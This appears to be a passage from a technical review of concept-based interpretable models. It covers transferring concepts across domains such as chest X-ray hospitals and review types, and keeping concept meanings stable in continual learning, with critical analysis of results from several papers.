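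To find such cases in a network, they compare pairs of named concepts with the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose two named concepts have a similarity of −0.4, and their similarities with some feature are −0.6 and −0.5. Because both are negatively similar to the feature, they might be expected to be positively similar to each other, but they aren't. This kind of contradiction in signs makes the feature a candidate for a missing concept.

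The result depends on how similarity is measured. Ordinary angles between vectors showed no reliable difference in contradictions between 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round Earth (p = 0.12). A measure that gives more weight to directions that change the model's prediction in uncertain cases showed more contradictions on the round Earth (p = 0.005). So even if the angles between "striped", "shiny" and "woven" are unchanged after a transfer from animals to fabrics, the fabrics may still require a concept that the animals did not.

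Adding concepts makes explanations more work to read. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to mark which concepts they could see in a photograph and then guess the network's output. Explanations used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a control group saw example images instead. Participants given 32 concepts judged five photographs instead of ten, because ten made the study too long and overwhelming. No one will check a bank of 170 or 989 concepts for every image, so in practice explanations have to use short lists of active concepts.

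### What people carry over

Even a faithful concept can mislead someone who assumes it matters as much in the new model as in the old one. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) studied this with models that predict from tables of named measurements. Its explanations were weighted sums in which, for example, each year of age might add 0.5 points to diabetes risk and each percentage point of average blood sugar might add 15.

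Participants learned the explanation for one task and then predicted the output of a related one, such as heart disease after diabetes, or coarse airborne particles after fine ones. For the new task, some got no explanation, some saw the old weights again, and some saw only the new weights. The rest saw the old weights with the change to each. For example, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and blood sugar counts 5.1 times less and in the opposite direction. To keep the list of changes short, the explanation was trained with a penalty on every multiplier that differed from 1.

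In a preliminary study with 16 students, those who got no explanation for the new task understood the old task's explanation well and applied it to the new task, where it was wrong. In the main study, with 400 participants, those who were shown the changes predicted the new explanation's output most accurately in both applications and best understood how much each weight had changed. They did not reliably remember the new weights better than participants who saw only the new weights.

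A second experiment, with 222 participants, kept the same task but changed the measurements, for example replacing body mass index and blood pressure with weight and height. The explanation now included a grid of numbers relating each new measurement to each old one. People who saw the grid understood these relations better, but they predicted the output no better than people who were just given the new weights. Wang and colleagues describe their method as the most helpful for understanding the second domain, but the first experiment supports that description better than this one does.

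The finding about people who got no explanation matters most for concept transfer. A radiologist who has learned how one model weighs bone spurs will probably expect the next model to weigh them the same way, so an engineer who reuses a concept should show the new weight next to the old one. But "age" and "blood sugar" meant the same thing in both tasks, and participants only had to learn new weights. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether people would notice if a concept kept its name but changed its meaning. The behaviour of some participants in the preliminary round for the second experiment suggests they might not. One student, given no explanation for the new measurements, copied the old weights across by their position on the screen, including those for measurements that the two models did not share.

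## Adapting concepts to a new domain that has no concept labels

Because concept labels are expensive, several research groups have tried to adapt concepts to a new domain, such as another hospital's X-rays, without labelling any of its images for concepts. They usually rely instead on either an existing model's predictions or an assumption about how the two domains resemble each other.

### Replacing a chest X-ray classifier with rules

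In *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023) began with an ordinary image network trained on 220,763 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. They treated each of five conditions as a separate yes-or-no problem, including effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Their concepts were 107 anatomical terms and findings that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. A concept detector turns the frozen network's activations into scores for these concepts.

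They then replaced the network (the "black box") with several small models, called experts. Each expert predicts the disease from the concept scores, and its reasoning can be written as a logical rule. For effusion, one expert relied on two concepts about the lining of the lungs and another on only one of them. Each expert has a selector, a small network that uses the concept scores to compute the probability that the expert should handle an image. The image goes to that expert if the probability is 0.5 or above.

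An expert's coverage is the average of its selector's probabilities, roughly the share of images the expert handles. Training sets a minimum coverage for each class. Ghosh and colleagues found that without separate minimums, the early experts tended to handle all the diseased images without distinguishing between forms of the disease.

The residual is the difference between the black box's score and the expert's. If the black box gives an image 2.0 and the expert gives it 0.3, the residual is 1.7. A new classifier on the same frozen activations learns to reproduce the residuals of the images that no expert has taken, and it serves as the black box for the next round. In round $k$, the expert $g^k$ and its selector $\pi^k$ learn from the previous black box $f^{k-1}$, and an image $x$ with concept scores $c$ contributes

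$$\ell\big(f^{k-1}(x),\, g^k(c)\big)\; \pi^k(c) \prod_{j<k} \big(1 - \pi^j(c)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. If the selector in round one gives an image 0.2 and the selector in round two gives it 0.9, the image counts towards the second expert with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Four or five experts per disease were enough to cover at least 90% of the images. On effusion, the experts scored 0.93 on the ranking measure used for the skin lesions, compared with 0.92 for the black box, but their score covers only the 90% of images they accepted. With the final residual included, so that every image got a prediction, the score was 0.91.

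### Moving the rules to another hospital

The target was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, for which Ghosh and colleagues had disease labels but no concept labels. Their transfer algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the source black box on a small random sample of target images, and keep the images whose disease label it predicts correctly.
2. Run the source concept detector on those images and record its outputs as guessed concept labels.
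3. Train a new concept detector on the guessed labels and on the remaining target images. This is semi-supervised learning, in which the detector's own predictions serve as labels for the images that have none.
4. Use the new detector to score the concepts in every target image.
5. Tune the selectors, the experts and the final residual for five epochs, meaning five passes through the training images.

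They tried this with 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 15% of CheXpert's training data, and fine-tuned the original black box for five epochs on the same images for comparison. The tuned experts did about 5% better on average for effusion and cardiomegaly. They also transferred experts for edema, but did not claim this gain for it. At 2.5% of the data, tuning the black box took about 776 trillion arithmetic operations (teraflops), roughly 120,000 times the 0.0065 trillion for tuning the experts.

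Ghosh and colleagues attribute the result to concepts that are "domain-invariant", but they assumed this invariance when they designed the method and did not test it. They report no concept accuracy on CheXpert, so the experiment can't show whether "effusion" depends on the same findings in CheXpert as in MIMIC-CXR.

The guessed labels give little reason to expect better concepts. The new detector is trained on the same frozen activations as the old one, with the old detector's outputs as labels, so the old detector already fits these labels perfectly. If the old detector mistakes a Stanford scanner's contrast for a lung opacity, the new one learns the same mistake. The semi-supervised step can move the boundary between "present" and "absent", but it adds no outside information about which images contain the concept.

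Keeping only the correctly diagnosed images does not solve this problem, because a correct diagnosis is weak evidence for any particular concept. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), a radiologist's table of links between concepts and diagnoses associates opacities weakly with suspected cancer, pneumonia and cardiac failure. A model can therefore diagnose pneumonia correctly and still be wrong about opacities. The filter can also discard the most useful images. In MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia appears in about 3% of the test images. A black box that called every image healthy would be right about the other 97%, so the filter would keep every healthy image and discard every diseased one.

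### Testing the claim of cheap and accurate transfer

The 5% gain was measured on the experts without the final residual, and these experts make predictions only for the images their selectors accept. Ghosh and colleagues also transferred only the first three experts for each disease, because the later ones handle harder images. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from leaving out hard images. For example, a model that is right on 95% of the easiest four fifths of images and 60% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 88%. Leaving out the hardest fifth would raise that to 95% without improving any predictions. A comparison on the same images would show whether this happened.

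The difference in computation is also smaller than it looks. The backbone must process each image before the image can have concept scores, and 0.0065 teraflops is far too little to include that step. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass of training takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. One forward pass over the images would then take a fifteenth of the computation used for five epochs of fine-tuning, or about 52 teraflops. Including this forward pass reduces the ratio from 120,000 to about 15. If the 2.5% is the random sample in step 1 and step 4 covers the whole training set, as the algorithm is written, the forward passes alone would require about 2,100 teraflops, more than fine-tuning the black box.

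Fine-tuning also changed every layer of the black box, which takes a lot of compute and can work poorly when there are few labelled images. An engineer would normally also try freezing the backbone and retraining only the last layer. Ghosh and colleagues used DenseNet-121, which produces 1,024 features, so for a yes-or-no diagnosis the last layer has about a thousand weights and takes very little compute to train. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the advantage comes from the concepts or from leaving the backbone unchanged.

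If the target hospital keeps radiology reports, they could be used for the missing test of concept accuracy. Rafferty and colleagues labeled 11 concepts in 40,083 pairs of X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, using phrase lists chosen by a radiologist and rules for negation. They did so partly because the dataset's original program-generated disease labels are known to be noisy. The same lists could label a few hundred target X-rays, although a report may omit a finding that is visible in the image.

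### Aligning the two domains

Other methods try to make the concept scores, or something close to them, behave similarly in both domains. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this during training, as does *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024), though the latter's concepts have no names. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) adapts a trained model after deployment. *EviSnap* (Dai and El-Roby, 2026) works with product reviews instead of images.

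| Method | What it aligns | Labels it uses | Concept accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Nothing directly; a new detector copies the old one's guesses | Source diseases and concepts, some target diseases | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | The concept representations of all images | Source classes and concepts | Reported |
| Sinha and colleagues | The average concepts of each class | Source classes, a few target classes | Not reported; they measure overlap within a class |
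| Choi and colleagues | The concept scores of each guessed class | Source statistics, guessed target classes | Not reported |
| Dai and El-Roby | Users' tastes, through shared phrases | Target ratings by other users | Not reported; they measure rating error |

Xu and colleagues represent each concept by two vectors per image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the predicted probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present:

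$$v_i = \hat c_i\, v_i^{(+)} + (1 - \hat c_i)\, v_i^{(-)}$$

The last part of the model predicts the class from these mixtures. A separate network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from them whether an image came from the source or the target. The rest of the model is trained to make source and target mixtures indistinguishable to the discriminator, while still predicting the source's concepts and classes correctly.

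Making a concept detector's scores have the same distribution in both domains causes errors if the concept is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose 40% of the source fabrics are striped but only 10% of the target fabrics are. If the detector is correct on the source and its score distributions match, it will also label 40% of the target fabrics as striped, so it will be wrong about at least 30% of all target fabrics.

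Xu and colleagues therefore limit the reward for confusing the discriminator. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda_d \min(\mathcal{L}_d,\, \tau)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error on the classes, $\mathcal{L}_c$ the error on the concepts and $\mathcal{L}_d$ the discriminator's error. Once $\mathcal{L}_d$ reaches the threshold τ, making the domains more alike earns nothing. A discriminator that can only guess has an error of log 2, or about 0.693, so τ must be lower than that to have the intended effect. In five of their nine transfers, however, Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.7. With a well-trained discriminator, the limit then never applies and the method aligns the domains completely.

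They tested the method on birds with changed backgrounds and on digits in different styles. The table compares it with an ordinary concept bottleneck model without adaptation. All figures are percentages measured on the target. Concept predictions are scored with F1, the measure also used for the descriptions of tissue slides.

| Transfer | Concept F1, ordinary → adapted | Task accuracy, ordinary → adapted |
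|---|---|---|
| Birds, land or water | 83.9 → 85.0 | 74.8 → 92.9 |
| Birds, 200 species | 83.1 → 85.1 | 63.9 → 75.9 |
| Birds, 200 species, original photographs as source | 82.1 → 82.8 | 63.9 → 74.7 |
| Plain digits to coloured digits | 72.9 → 97.2 | 49.7 → 95.2 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 79.5 → 91.0 | 65.0 → 82.5 |
| Handwritten digits to postal digits | 79.3 → 97.5 | 61.8 → 96.0 |

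On the birds, concept predictions improved only slightly, while task accuracy rose by 11 to 18 points. Most of that gain probably came from other information in the mixed vectors, which hold much more than a yes or no for each concept. On the digits, concept predictions also improved, and by a large amount. But those concepts are 11 shapes, such as "ring" and "corner", that the digit's identity seems to determine, so a model that recognises the digit could infer them without detecting any shapes.

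Reporting F1 was a good choice because accuracy alone can be misleading. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on dermatology images of lighter skin and tested on images of darker skin got 94% of the concept labels right, but its F1 was only 52%.

Alignment can also make concept predictions less accurate. When Xu and colleagues added a concept layer to a standard domain adaptation method, its concept F1 on the land and water birds was 71.9%, compared with 83.9% for the model with no adaptation. Their version of the covariate-shift bound does not rule this out, because it limits the task error on the target and not the concept error.

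### Adapting a model already in use

Choi and colleagues assume the source data are no longer available. They keep only the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each source class. For each batch of target images, they guess the classes with two predictors and use whichever is more confident. One is CLIP, which compares each image with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and the other is a linear classifier trained on the source activations.

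The method then adapts the model in three steps. First, it moves the concept vectors so that the scores of each guessed class resemble the source scores for that class. It then refits the last layer to the guessed classes. Finally, it adds a few new concept vectors, usually five, with their own weights.

Moving the vectors makes sense if the images have become blurred or noisy, since the same concepts are present but produce different activations. It is a mistake if the concepts in the images have changed. In one test, the source dataset shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the target dataset swaps the backgrounds. Source landbirds score high on "forest", so this step moves the "forest" vector towards a direction that also gives target landbirds a high score, even though those birds are now on water. If the vector moved far enough, it would detect water but still be labelled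 "forest".

A penalty on the distance from the original vectors limits the damage. When Choi and colleagues weakened this penalty on the bird task and used this step alone, accuracy on the worse of the two classes fell almost to zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less when they used all three steps, but the later steps can restore class accuracy even if the "forest" concept no longer represents forests.

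The main improvement is on the same birds, where adaptation raised a post-hoc concept model's score from 32.0% to 60.7%. The original score was worse than random guessing between the two classes because the model was using the background. CLIP alone scored 61.1%, so the adapted model did about as well as one of the predictors that supplied its labels. On cats and dogs with changed surroundings, the adapted model scored 93.7% and CLIP 94.7%.

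Adaptation can make the model worse when CLIP's guesses are bad. When Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to the cat and dog images, CLIP's accuracy fell to 70.5%, and moving the vectors and refitting the last layer lowered the concept model's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues ran the method on 200 bird species, where CLIP was right 1.9% of the time. The post-hoc model scored 29.0% without adaptation and 0.8% with it.

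Choi and colleagues also tested the method's potential by replacing the guesses with the true classes. On corrupted photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, far above the 66.0% the same model had scored on clean photographs before adaptation. This gain is weak evidence for the value of better guesses, because the method adapts to a batch and then makes its predictions on that same batch, so with true labels it was largely reproducing the answers it had just been given.

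Choi and colleagues use names assigned after the adaptation to judge what the new vectors mean. A program compares each vector's scores with CLIP's scores for a list of phrases and picks the closest phrase, if it is close enough. Three of the five new vectors on the bird task were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which they take as a sign that the model learned concepts that do not depend on the background. But landbirds and waterbirds both have all three, so their presence can't separate the classes. The vectors may respond to differences in the shape of wings or beaks, which the names do not convey. Land-related concepts had also begun to count in favour of "waterbird". This suits the swapped backgrounds, but it means that the model still relies on the background.

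### Shared concepts that no one has labelled

Sinha and colleagues use no concept names. Their network learns its own concepts, and for each class it keeps an average of the concept scores of source and target images. Training pulls every image towards the average for its class. It also pulls together altered copies of the same image, such as crops and recoloured versions, and pushes different images apart. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they use a few labelled images from the target domain.

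These additions raised the network's accuracy on the digit tasks from 43% to 60% for one transfer and from 92% to 95% for another. Gains on photographs and drawings of office objects were smaller, and accuracy fell slightly on a few transfers. Sinha and colleagues evaluate the concepts by measuring the overlap between the sets of concepts active in two images of the same class. With handwritten digits as the target, this score rose from 0.86 to 0.94.

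Despite its name, the "concept fidelity" score measures consistency, and a network can be consistent without having learned any useful concepts. The number of concepts was set equal to the number of classes, so a network that devoted one concept to each class would score a perfect 1, even though its concepts would only duplicate the class labels. The example images suggest that this did not happen everywhere. One concept grouped alarm clocks with rotary telephones in both artworks and photographs, apparently because both have round faces, but nobody checked how often that concept correctly identified roundness.

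Dai and El-Roby's problem is to predict how a person will rate music from that person's film reviews. A language model extracts short phrases such as "fast pacing" from the reviews, each with the sentence that supports it. A program groups similar phrases from both domains into one set of concepts. A user's vector $a_S$ has a positive entry for each concept the user praises and a negative one for each concept the user criticises, and a matrix $M$ converts film tastes into music tastes:

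$$a_T = M a_S$$

$M$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every concept unchanged, and a penalty of $\lVert M - I \rVert_F^2$ keeps it close to the identity. The ratings that other users gave in the target domain determine how far $M$ moves from there. Across six transfers between books, films and music, the average error was 0.818 stars, compared with 0.845 for the best comparison method that also used review text.

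The model predicts a rating by adding one term per concept to fixed adjustments for the item and the overall average. Dai and El-Roby found that removing the concepts with the largest terms changed the prediction far more than removing random ones. This is evidence that the model uses the concepts it displays, but not that a concept means the same thing in both domains.

Readers can check a concept's meaning directly in its supporting sentences. In Dai and El-Roby's example, the concept "great value" raises a predicted music rating by 0.32 stars. In the supporting sentence from the user's film reviews, the user praises something's quality by calling it worth every penny, but in the one from the album's reviews, the reviewer says that the set costs about five dollars.

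## Keeping a concept's meaning through a sequence of training tasks

A model that stays in use may have to learn from many new datasets in turn, often after its owners have deleted the old images to save space or protect privacy. Continual learning is the study of how to train a model under these conditions. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages what the model learned from earlier data.

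Suppose the fabric catalogue contains stripes and checks in its first season but only florals in its second. Training in the second season adjusts the weights to reduce errors on florals, which may damage the weights that detect stripes. That season's images contain no stripes, so testing on them would not expose the damage. Freezing the weights would protect the stripe detector, but the model could then learn nothing about petals. *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) attributes forgetting to this trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn, and stability, the ability to retain.

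Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, measured forgetting with pairs of handwritten digits whose only label is their sum. Their benchmark, MNAdd-Seq, has nine tasks. The first contains sums of 0 and 1, the next sums of 2 and 3, and so on up to 16 and 17, which only 7s, 8s and 9s can produce. The digits are the concepts. A network looks at each image separately and gives a probability to each value from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule does the addition:

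$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{a+b=y} p(a \mid x_1)\, p(b \mid x_2)$$

This design, DeepProbLog, got about 96% of sums and 99% of digits right when it trained on all the tasks at once. When it trained on them in order with no protection against forgetting, it ended with 6.9% of sums and 6.7% of digits right.

DeepProbLog cannot forget its addition rule, because the rule has no weights to overwrite. Marconato and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck model that had to learn addition from examples. With their best protection against forgetting and concept labels for 10% of the data, it still classified 78% of digits correctly but got only 38% of sums right, mainly because its last layer had forgotten how to combine the digits. With the same protection and no concept labels, DeepProbLog got 72% of sums right.

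### Correct sums from misread digits

The sums in MNAdd-Seq leave no room for a consistent misreading, but a smaller set of sums can. In a second benchmark, MNAdd-Shortcut, the first task shows only 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. Let $t$ be the value the network gives to images of a 6. To get the first two sums right, it must read a 0 as $6-t$ and a 4 as $10-t$. The sum 4 + 8 = 12 then makes an 8 equal to $12-(10-t) = 2+t$, and 2 + 8 = 10 makes a 2 equal to $8-t$. Every reading has to lie between 0 and 9. The reading of 4 rules out $t = 0$, and the reading of 0 rules out anything above 6, so six possibilities remain:

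| "6" is read as | "0" | "2" | "4" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Every row gets all four sums right, but only the last has the right digits. The other five are reasoning shortcuts, solutions that produce correct labels and satisfy the rules but use concepts with unintended meanings. Marconato and colleagues found that networks often learn the first row. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and once the network reads it as a 9, the sums determine the other four readings.

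The network also cannot split its probability between rows. It classifies the two images independently, so if it gave a 6 some chance of being a 5 and some chance of being a 6, part of its probability would fall on a wrong sum. Training therefore pushes it towards assigning a single digit to each image, whether or not that digit is correct.

More sums would not necessarily determine $t$. Both 2 + 6 = 8 and 0 + 8 = 8 hold in every row, because $t$ cancels. But 0 + 4 = 4 gives $16 - 2t = 4$, so $t = 6$. A single concept label, such as marking a 6 as a 6, would also determine $t$. Any of the five digits would do, because the sums connect them all. Without 4 + 8, the digits would split into two unconnected groups, 0, 4 and 6 in one and 2 and 8 in the other, and each group would need its own label.

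The first theorem in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* shows that a model fits the labels as well as possible if and only if, for every training example, it puts all its probability on combinations of concepts that the rules allow for the correct label. The true combination is always one of these, but there may be others. Task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model's concepts have their intended meanings, even when the rules are correct and the reasoning is exact.

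Systems other than DeepProbLog also have this problem. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), shortcuts arise however a system implements its reasoning step, and researchers have found them even in a system that reasons entirely on lists of activations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) notes that remedies that don't use concept labels, such as also training the network to reconstruct its input, work only in limited settings. It proposes a prototype-based architecture, which reduces the number of shortcuts if the network's activations form clusters.

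Some rules don't determine which name a model gives each concept. In CLE4EVR, a third benchmark, each picture shows two solid objects, and the model has to decide whether they share a shape and whether they share a colour. There are ten shapes and ten colours, and each of the five tasks uses two of each that appear in no other task. Because the labels depend only on whether two values match, a model could swap "red" and "green" throughout without making an error. It could also treat the grey of one task and the blue of another as the same colour, because no training picture contains both. Without concept labels, one method classified 85.5% of pictures correctly but identified only 11.1% of shapes and colours, about the same as guessing among ten options.

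### Preserving concept predictions

Marconato and colleagues propose a method called COOL, which relies on a few concept labels and a store of past examples. People label the concepts in a small share of each task's examples, and an ordinary error term trains the network to match them. The program also stores some examples with their labels and with the concept probabilities that the model gave them before the new task began. It must keep the old task's rules as well, in case the rules change. While the model trains on the next task, it also minimises the average over the stored examples of

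$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}(c \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)\big) - \beta \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

The second term rewards correct labels on old examples. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new concept probabilities agree and grows as they separate. Say the old model gave an image a 90% chance of being a 6 and a 10% chance of being a 5, and the new model gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is then

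$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31$$

Replaying labels alone would not have this effect. A network that moves from the last row of the digit table to the first still gets every stored sum right, so a penalty on wrong sums does not discourage the move. Dark experience replay, the strongest general-purpose competitor in the MNAdd-Seq test, has the same limitation because it stores the old model's scores for the labels. COOL penalises the move because the network's digit readings have changed.

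A second theorem connects this penalty to error on earlier tasks. After $t$ tasks, the new model's average loss over all of them is at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\,L_{\text{current}} + \frac{t-1}{t}\big(L_{\text{previous}} + \gamma D\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{current}}$ is the new model's loss on the current task, $L_{\text{previous}}$ is the old model's average loss on the earlier tasks, and $D$ is the total absolute change in concept probabilities over the training examples. The argument is that the rules are fixed, so the probability of a label cannot change by more than the concept probabilities do. The loss is a logarithm of that probability, so its change is at most the change in probability divided by the smallest probability that either model gives to a correct label.

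That division can make the bound very loose. The constant $\gamma$ also divides by the number of examples, so the bound depends on the average drift per example. But if either model gives even one correct label a probability of 0.01, the bound multiplies that average by 100. COOL also measures drift only on its stored examples (1,000 in the digit experiments), whereas the bound covers all the training data. So the theorem gives a good reason for using the penalty, but it doesn't provide a useful estimate of the error.

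The bound also doesn't guarantee that the concepts were right in the first place. Suppose the old model reads every 6 as a 1 and every 4 as a 9. If the new model does the same, drift is zero and the old sums stay correct, but both models will compute 4 + 1 as 10. The experiments support this. Without concept labels, COOL read 24.1% of digits correctly on MNAdd-Shortcut, compared with 49.4% for training with no protection.

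*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) describes the same fault in methods that preserve explanations. These methods store a map of the pixels that influenced the classifier's answer and penalise later changes to the map. If the classifier was already relying on foliage behind a bird, the penalty trains it to keep doing so. The paper's alternative takes its targets from outside the classifier. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as "curved beak", a segmentation model finds them in the stored images, and training rewards the classifier for relying on those regions. The segmentation model can make mistakes too, and relying on the beak region does not show that the classifier responds to the beak's curve rather than its colour.

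### How much a few concept labels achieved

On MNAdd-Seq, where no shortcuts exist, COOL needed no concept labels. Its clearest advantage was in forward transfer, which is the model's accuracy on the next task before training on it, minus an untrained network's accuracy. COOL scored 83% and dark experience replay scored 45%, though the replay score had a standard deviation of 24 points over ten runs. From the sixth task on, the sums contain no new digits, so a model that still recognizes the earlier digits can add them without training on the new task. Accuracy on sums at the end of the sequence was much closer, at 71.9% for COOL and 68.3% for dark experience replay.

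The benchmarks with shortcuts are a harder test. The table gives results with and without concept labels for 1% of the training data, which is about 30 examples per task in MNAdd-Shortcut and 12 in CLE4EVR. "Replay" is dark experience replay, and all figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and method | Labels correct on the training tasks | Concepts correct | Labels correct on unseen combinations |
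|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, replay, no concept labels | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Digits, COOL, no concept labels | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Digits, replay, 1% | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
| Digits, COOL, 1% | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Objects, replay, no concept labels | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| Objects, COOL, no concept labels | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| Objects, replay, 1% | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| Objects, COOL, 1% | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

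With 1% of concept labels, the best of the seven other methods reached 12.9% on unseen digit pairs and 32.4% on unseen object pairs, about 40 and 60 points below COOL. On the digit training tasks, replay got more sums right than COOL but misread half the digits, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy on those tasks would have chosen replay. The misread half is probably the even digits, because the second task contains only odd digits, and a network can learn those perfectly while starting to use a shortcut on the stored sums of even digits.

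Concept labels without a penalty on drift did not keep the concepts' meanings stable. With replay, the network still got 49.5% of digits correct after the share of concept labels was raised from 1% to 10%. The network learns the current task's digits from the labels, but nothing stops it from reading those digits differently after training on the next task.

Every picture in the test of unseen object pairs shows two objects that differ in both shape and colour, so a model that always answered "different" would score 100%. The result still supports COOL, because its concept accuracy was also high and most of the other methods scored close to what a model would if it had merged ten colours into two concepts and ten shapes into two. Such a model would call a random pair different in both respects about a quarter of the time.

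In theory one label is enough to identify the digits in the first task, but a network can fit one labelled image of a 6 and still read all the other 6s as 1s. This is a reason to use 30 examples, since the labels have to cover enough styles of handwriting for the network to read the unlabelled images correctly. Marconato and colleagues also chose the settings of every method with validation data from all the tasks together, which an engineer facing an unknown sequence of tasks would not have.

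### When the meaning does not stay constant

COOL assumes that $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a concept given an image, is the same in every task. The images and the rules that map concepts to labels may change. This is covariate shift repeated with each new task. The assumption is reasonable for many physical properties. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a pedestrian on the road rules out a route whatever the weather.

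This method fails if people redefine a concept. Suppose the owner of the fabric catalogue decides in the third season that checks count as striped. The store still contains checked fabrics with a low probability for "striped", so the penalty works against the new labels, and the weights α and β partly determine which meaning the model learns. The engineer would have to delete those stored predictions or replace them with people's corrections.

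A concept may also depend on something outside the image. Whether a lesion "has grown" depends on the previous scan, so two identical images can have different correct labels. A detector that receives only one image cannot represent this concept and can only guess, even if later training leaves its scores unchanged.

The rules must also be correct. If a rule contradicts the true concepts, a model that has learned those concepts cannot satisfy it, and training will favour a model that satisfies the rule by assigning the concepts the wrong meanings.

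### Concepts that people name later

New tasks often introduce new concepts, which old images may also show. In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bird classifier that gains the concept "webbed feet" when geese are added, after its developers have deleted the photographs of ducks. They used a vision-language model to find images that matched the concepts introduced with the second task. On average across three datasets, 35.7% of the matches were images from earlier classes.

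An earlier method, from *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024), handles missing concept labels badly. It freezes the backbone after the first task and fits the concept layer by linear regression. Regression needs only certain running totals over the images, so adding each task's contribution to those totals gives exactly the same weights as fitting all the data at once. Lai, Hu and colleagues call this "absolute knowledge memory". But their formula enters a zero for every concept that has no label in a task. If a task has no label for webbed feet, every duck in it counts as an example of feet that are not webbed, and these errors stay in the totals.

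Ji and colleagues store a different total. For each image, let $z$ be the backbone's activations and $u$ the vector that the vision-language model gives the image. That model scores a phrase with vector $e$ as $u \cdot e$. To fit a linear detector for the phrase, regression needs the average of $z$ times this score, and

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,(u \cdot e)] = \mathbb{E}[z u^{\top}]\, e$$

The matrix on the right does not depend on the phrase, so a program can compute it while the duck photographs are available, delete them, and multiply the matrix by the vector for "webbed feet" a year later. Combining the result with the average of $zz^{\top}$ gives exactly the detector that regression on all the images would have produced.

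This method's stored totals let its detectors recover 48.5% of the vision-language model's matches in old bird photographs, the same as a model that had kept every photograph. CI-CBM, an earlier method that does not store these totals, recovered 23.0%. This method's detectors learn from the vision-language model's scores, so they can inherit its errors.

Ji and colleagues also address a form of leakage in which the classifier uses errors in concept scores to tell classes apart. For example, it can distinguish ducks from geese if equally visible webbed feet get lower scores on ducks. To discourage this, they add a penalty for differences between the class scores that come from predicted concepts and those that come from the vision-language model's own concept scores. The penalty is stronger for similar classes.

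### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Lai and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in concept accuracy from its earlier peak. If $A_{j,k}$ is the concept accuracy on task $k$ after training on task $j$, the forgetting rate after task $t$ is

$$F_t = \frac{1}{t-1} \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Big( \max_{j<t} A_{j,k} - A_{t,k} \Big)$$

The paper's formula for concepts also includes the current task in the maximum, which would make negative values impossible. Its results include several negative values, so they were probably calculated with the version above.

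On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the rate averaged 0.004 for their method and 0.277 for an ordinary bottleneck model that trained on each task in turn. On the birds, it was −0.0004 for their method and −0.0082 for the ordinary model, which by this measure forgot slightly less. But the ordinary model's concept accuracy was only 69%, compared with 82% for their method. The rate compares a model with its own earlier performance, so it can be low for a model that never learned the concepts well. Even 82% is well below the roughly 97% that Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models reached after training on all the species at once.

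In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) test whether each concept score still matches its name. They compare the pattern of a score's values over all the test images with CLIP's scores for every phrase in the concept bank. The concept passes if its name is among the five closest phrases. Like COOL, their method penalises changes in old concept scores, but it measures those changes on the new task's images, so it doesn't need to store old ones.

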